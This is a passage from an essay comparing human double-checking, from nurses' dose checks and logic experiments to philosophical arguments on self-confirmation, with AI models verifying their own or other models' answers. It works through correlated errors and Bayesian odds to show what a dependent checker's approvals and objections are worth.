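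As a check, though, this is weaker than it looks. People still accepted about a third of the bad arguments and rejected over 40% of the good ones. On the swapped problem, one of the two answers was always right, so guessing between them would have been right half the time. Participants were right 62% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second. They had started at 41% and 43%, so much of their improvement may have come from being shown the right answer.

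About half of the participants noticed the swap, and the researchers left those participants out of the main results. They had more often been right in the first place than those who didn't notice. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the others weren't paying much attention to the problems or their own answers.

The swap made participants think both that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves held a different view. Trouche and colleagues attributed much of the effect to disagreement, because people examine an argument more closely when they reject its conclusion. A developer who only hides the author's name from a checker is therefore not repeating this experiment.

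### Buying a second copy of the newspaper

Philosophers have asked whether a source can confirm itself. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by picturing the timetable. The picture comes from the same memory that is in doubt. Wittgenstein compares this to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

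A second copy of the same newspaper can reveal that a smudge turned a 3 into an 8 in the first. But if the reporter got the story wrong, every copy will repeat the mistake. Having the same model reread its work has the same limit.

Under David Christensen's independence principle, a person who faces disagreement should decide how much weight to give the other opinion without relying on the reasoning behind their own. Suppose one nurse calculates a dose of 308 mg and a colleague gets 140 mg. If the first nurse argues that the colleague must be wrong because the answer is 308, she has assumed that she is right. She should ask how often each of them gets such calculations right, and whether either was tired or in a hurry.

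Critics object that this principle can throw away good evidence. If the first nurse's reasoning is sound, it gives her a reason to think her colleague made a mistake, yet the principle requires her to set it aside. The usual defence is that sound reasoning and a confident mistake can feel the same to the person doing the reasoning. Both points apply to AI. A checker can benefit from seeing the generator's reasoning, as the models of human choice showed, but it shouldn't treat the generator's conclusion as a reason to trust that reasoning.

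The charge of circularity is broader and applies to how anyone comes to trust a checker. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver reads "full" on a fuel gauge, believes the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. A developer who reports that 98% of a model's answers passed its own check makes the same mistake if that figure is the only evidence that the answers are right.

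But a check doesn't have to be fully independent to be informative. It only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an approval changes the odds like this:

odds after approval = odds before × P(accept given right) / P(accept given wrong)

If a generator is right 90% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. Approval from a checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones raises those odds to 15.5 to 1, a probability of 94%. The 55% is the rate THERP gives for high dependence when k, the share of wrong answers an independent checker would accept, is 10%. Approval from an independent checker with the same k, which also accepts 95% of right answers, would raise the probability to 98.8%.

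The dependent checker's objections lose less of their value than its approvals do. After it objects, the answer is 50% likely to be right, compared with 33% for an independent checker. A self-check that rarely objects to right answers can therefore be useful for detecting errors, even when its approval is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

A check can be useful even if it isn't independent of the system it checks. But trusting it is circular until someone outside the system finds out which answers are correct and measures how often the check accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

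### A second person and a second copy

Experiments on one person's repeated guesses are a better guide to a model rereading its work than studies of two nurses are. Two nurses have gone to different schools, looked after different patients and made different mistakes, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights. The small vision models that Jin and colleagues tested also tended to make the same mistake on a second attempt.

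Correlated errors reduce the effective number of checkers. If the errors of 1,000 copies have a correlation of 0.5, the copies are equivalent to 1000/500.5, or about two, independent checkers. The same formula applies to people and models, but each system has its own error correlation, ρ.

The formula applies to averaging estimates, and correlated checkers can do worse than it implies when they give verdicts instead. Suppose each copy misses 10% of errors, and on half of all errors, chosen at random, every copy reaches the same verdict. On the other half they judge independently, so the correlation between any two is 0.5. All 1,000 copies will then miss the same 5% of errors, whereas two independent checkers with the same 10% miss rate would both miss only 1%.

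People also have evidence that isn't in the chart. A nurse who takes 308 mg to the bedside can see that the patient doesn't weigh 154 kg, and the patient may say that the last dose was smaller. People also get internal signals about their own slips within a fraction of a second. A model that has only the chart gets none of this unless a developer connects it to a scale, a camera or a person who can answer questions. The rate at which nurses catch errors at the bedside is therefore a poor guide to what a model would catch from the same documents.

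Responsibility is harder to compare between humans and AI. A nurse who misses an error can lose her licence and may have to live with having harmed a child, which gives her a reason to check carefully. A model has no such stake. But shared responsibility can also weaken human checks, because each of two nurses may rely on the other to catch errors. A developer can avoid giving a model a reason to rely on other checks by not mentioning them in its prompt.

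The second person is not fully independent, though. Nurses at the same hospital learn the same procedures, use the same formulary and read the same badly designed chart. They also defer to each other, which may be why a policy that required independence produced so little of it. Models from different developers differ too, but Kim and colleagues found that they share many wrong answers, so they may be more like coworkers with the same training than like strangers.

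### What a builder can borrow

Of these findings, the one about priming applies best to AI, as both a warning and an opportunity. A nurse can't easily avoid hearing what a colleague says about a drug, but a developer controls what goes into a model's context and can leave out the first answer every time, without straining anyone's working relationships. Software can therefore provide independence from the first answer, which the Sydney policy called for but achieved in 1% of cases, though it can't give the checker a different history.

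The benefit of waiting three weeks before guessing again applies only partly to AI. People forget their first guess and come back with different things on their mind. For an AI, starting a fresh context removes the first guess at once, but waiting longer would add nothing unless new evidence arrived in the meantime.

The logic experiments don't give a good reason to tell a model that someone else wrote its answer. When Khullar and colleagues changed only the author named in the prompt, a model's ratings hardly moved. It may be more useful to copy the disagreement in those experiments, as MirageCheck does with its competing answer. MirageCheck's high rate of false rejections also resembles the human results.

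THERP's five values shouldn't carry over at all, since they were never well supported even for people. But a developer can use Yang and Park's method to estimate a for a particular system:

a = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

Here w is the number of wrong answers in a sample from the generator, m is the number of those the checker accepted, and k is the share of equally difficult errors from other models that the checker accepts. If k is 40%, the odds ratios for the six vision models imply that they would accept 61–85% of their own errors. Then a would be between about 0.35 and 0.75, and most of the models would be closer to THERP's high level than to its moderate one.

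The hospital results can't be used to predict what share of errors a second model will catch, but they do suggest an experiment. A developer could run the same checker on the same doses with the first answer visible and with it hidden, and count the errors it misses each way. This is nearly impossible with people, because a nurse can't completely forget the first check before doing the second, whereas a model can start each run with no memory of the other.
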